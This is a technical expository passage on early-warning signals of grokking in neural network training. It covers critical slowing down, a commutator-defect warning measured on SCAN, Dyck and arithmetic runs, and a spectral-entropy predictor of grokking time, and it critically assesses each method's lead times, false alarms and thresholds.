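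| $a$ | Recovery time | Variance, relative to $a=1$ | Correlation between measurements one time unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 10 | 0.82 |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 100 | 0.98 |

An observer could see these changes without knowing the potential. But in a system with many variables, recovery slows only along the direction in which the potential is becoming flat. A push to a single $y_i$ in the thousand-variable example puts only about 3% of its length into that direction, and the rest decays at the usual speed.

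Some jumps happen without this warning. A network escaping from a saddle on a fixed landscape isn't losing a stable rest state. Strong noise can carry a system over a barrier long before the minimum flattens, and the fold with a corner has a constant recovery rate. Recovery also slows near a pitchfork whose new states grow gradually and near a steep crossover, so slowing can be a false alarm.

A researcher could look for critical slowing down in training by copying the network at intervals, slightly changing each copy's parameters, and counting the steps until the copy returns to the path of the original. Itin made a similar measurement near the limit on step size. The best-known warnings of grokking are based on other quantities.

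### Early warnings of grokking

A useful warning has to appear before networks grok and stay absent in networks that never will. It should also beat a simple clock.

Xu's warning signal in the SCAN and Dyck experiments is the commutator defect. A computer takes one gradient step on batch $A$ and then one on batch $B$, returns to the start, and takes the steps in the opposite order. If the end points are $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$, the defect is

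$$\mathcal D=\frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}$$

where $\eta g_A$ and $\eta g_B$ are the steps on the two batches. The defect is zero if the order doesn't matter, and it tends to be large where the loss is strongly curved. An approaching fold makes a direction flatter, so a rising defect isn't a sign of critical slowing down. Xu counts a warning when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early level.

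Of 13 SCAN runs, 12 grokked. In 11 of these, the warning came first, by between 800 and 112,000 steps. The twelfth grokked without any warning. Xu fitted the lead time $\Delta t$ to the grokking time $t_{\text{grok}}$ with

$$\Delta t=0.149\;t_{\text{grok}}^{1.18}$$

and emphasises that the exponent is greater than 1, which means that slower runs get proportionally more warning.

An alarm that went off at step 1,000 in every run would do about as well. The warnings came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking happened between steps 1,700 and 115,000, so the fixed alarm would have preceded grokking in all 12 runs. Fitting the same kind of formula to its lead times, in the same 11 runs, gives an exponent of 1.21. The warnings' exponent therefore follows largely from their coming early, whatever happens later.

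The formula also does not predict when a network will grok. At a learning rate of 0.0005, the warning appeared at step 1,500 in two runs, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. For the slowest run, the formula gives a lead time of about 140,000 steps, longer than the 115,000 steps the run took to grok.

False alarms are a more serious problem. In the arithmetic experiments, the defect rose at least 500-fold in runs that grokked, but it also rose 30- to 50-fold for the two operations that the network never learned, and a tenfold rise is enough to trigger the warning. Xu acknowledges that the two groups overlapped early in training and could be told apart only in retrospect. Combining the defect with the study's other geometric signals didn't separate them in advance either. Without weight decay, the operations that normally grokked failed to do so, but the defect still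 showed a comparable rise.

A false positive is a warning in a run that doesn't grok. The follow-up study reports no false positives among its six control runs on the grounds that none of them grokked, but the relevant number is how many of the six gave a warning.

The concentration of the path on one direction was not a general warning sign of grokking. The main component's share began to fall before grokking on Dyck, as in arithmetic, but was still rising on SCAN when the network grokked.

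Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tried to predict the time of grokking from a different variable. They measured how a network's internal activations vary across examples. If $p_k$ is the share of the variance in the $k$-th of $d$ principal directions, the normalised entropy is

$$\tilde H=-\frac{1}{\ln d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}p_k\ln p_k$$

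It equals 1 if the variance is spread evenly and 0 if it all lies in one direction. In ten runs of a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, the entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 at grokking. The remaining number of steps followed roughly

$$\Delta T = 245{,}000\,(\tilde H-0.609)^{1.65}$$

The fit accounts for about half the variance in the remaining time ($R^2 = 0.54$). The 95% prediction interval for a single run is about ±6,000 steps, while the average run grokked after 14,360 steps.

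This is better than six other predictors that Truong and colleagues tried, including the weight norm, but they did not include the number of steps already taken in the comparison. The entropy falls steadily, so it partly tracks that number. The 1,428 data points come from only ten runs, so there were ten grokking times to predict.

The paper also gives an average error of 4.1%, but this is for forecasts made one step before grokking, when a forecast of "now" would have been almost exactly right.

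Truong and colleagues compare the power law to critical slowing down, but in the fitted curve the entropy falls faster as grokking approaches. It falls by about 0.05 between 10,000 and 5,000 steps before grokking, and by about 0.036 in the last 1,000 steps alone. Critical slowing down is a slower recovery from disturbances, which neither figure measures.

The threshold is doubtful. The paper describes every run as falling below 0.609 before it grokked, but 0.609 is the average entropy at grokking, and individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. A run whose entropy had fallen steadily to 0.654 when it grokked had not yet reached 0.609.

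In one experiment, the researchers mixed a tenth of another example's activations into each example's activations. According to the paper, this kept the entropy from falling below the threshold, yet all ten networks still grokked, about 5,000 steps late on average. In another experiment, a network without attention memorised addition modulo 41 and its entropy fell to 0.15, but it had not grokked after 80,000 steps.
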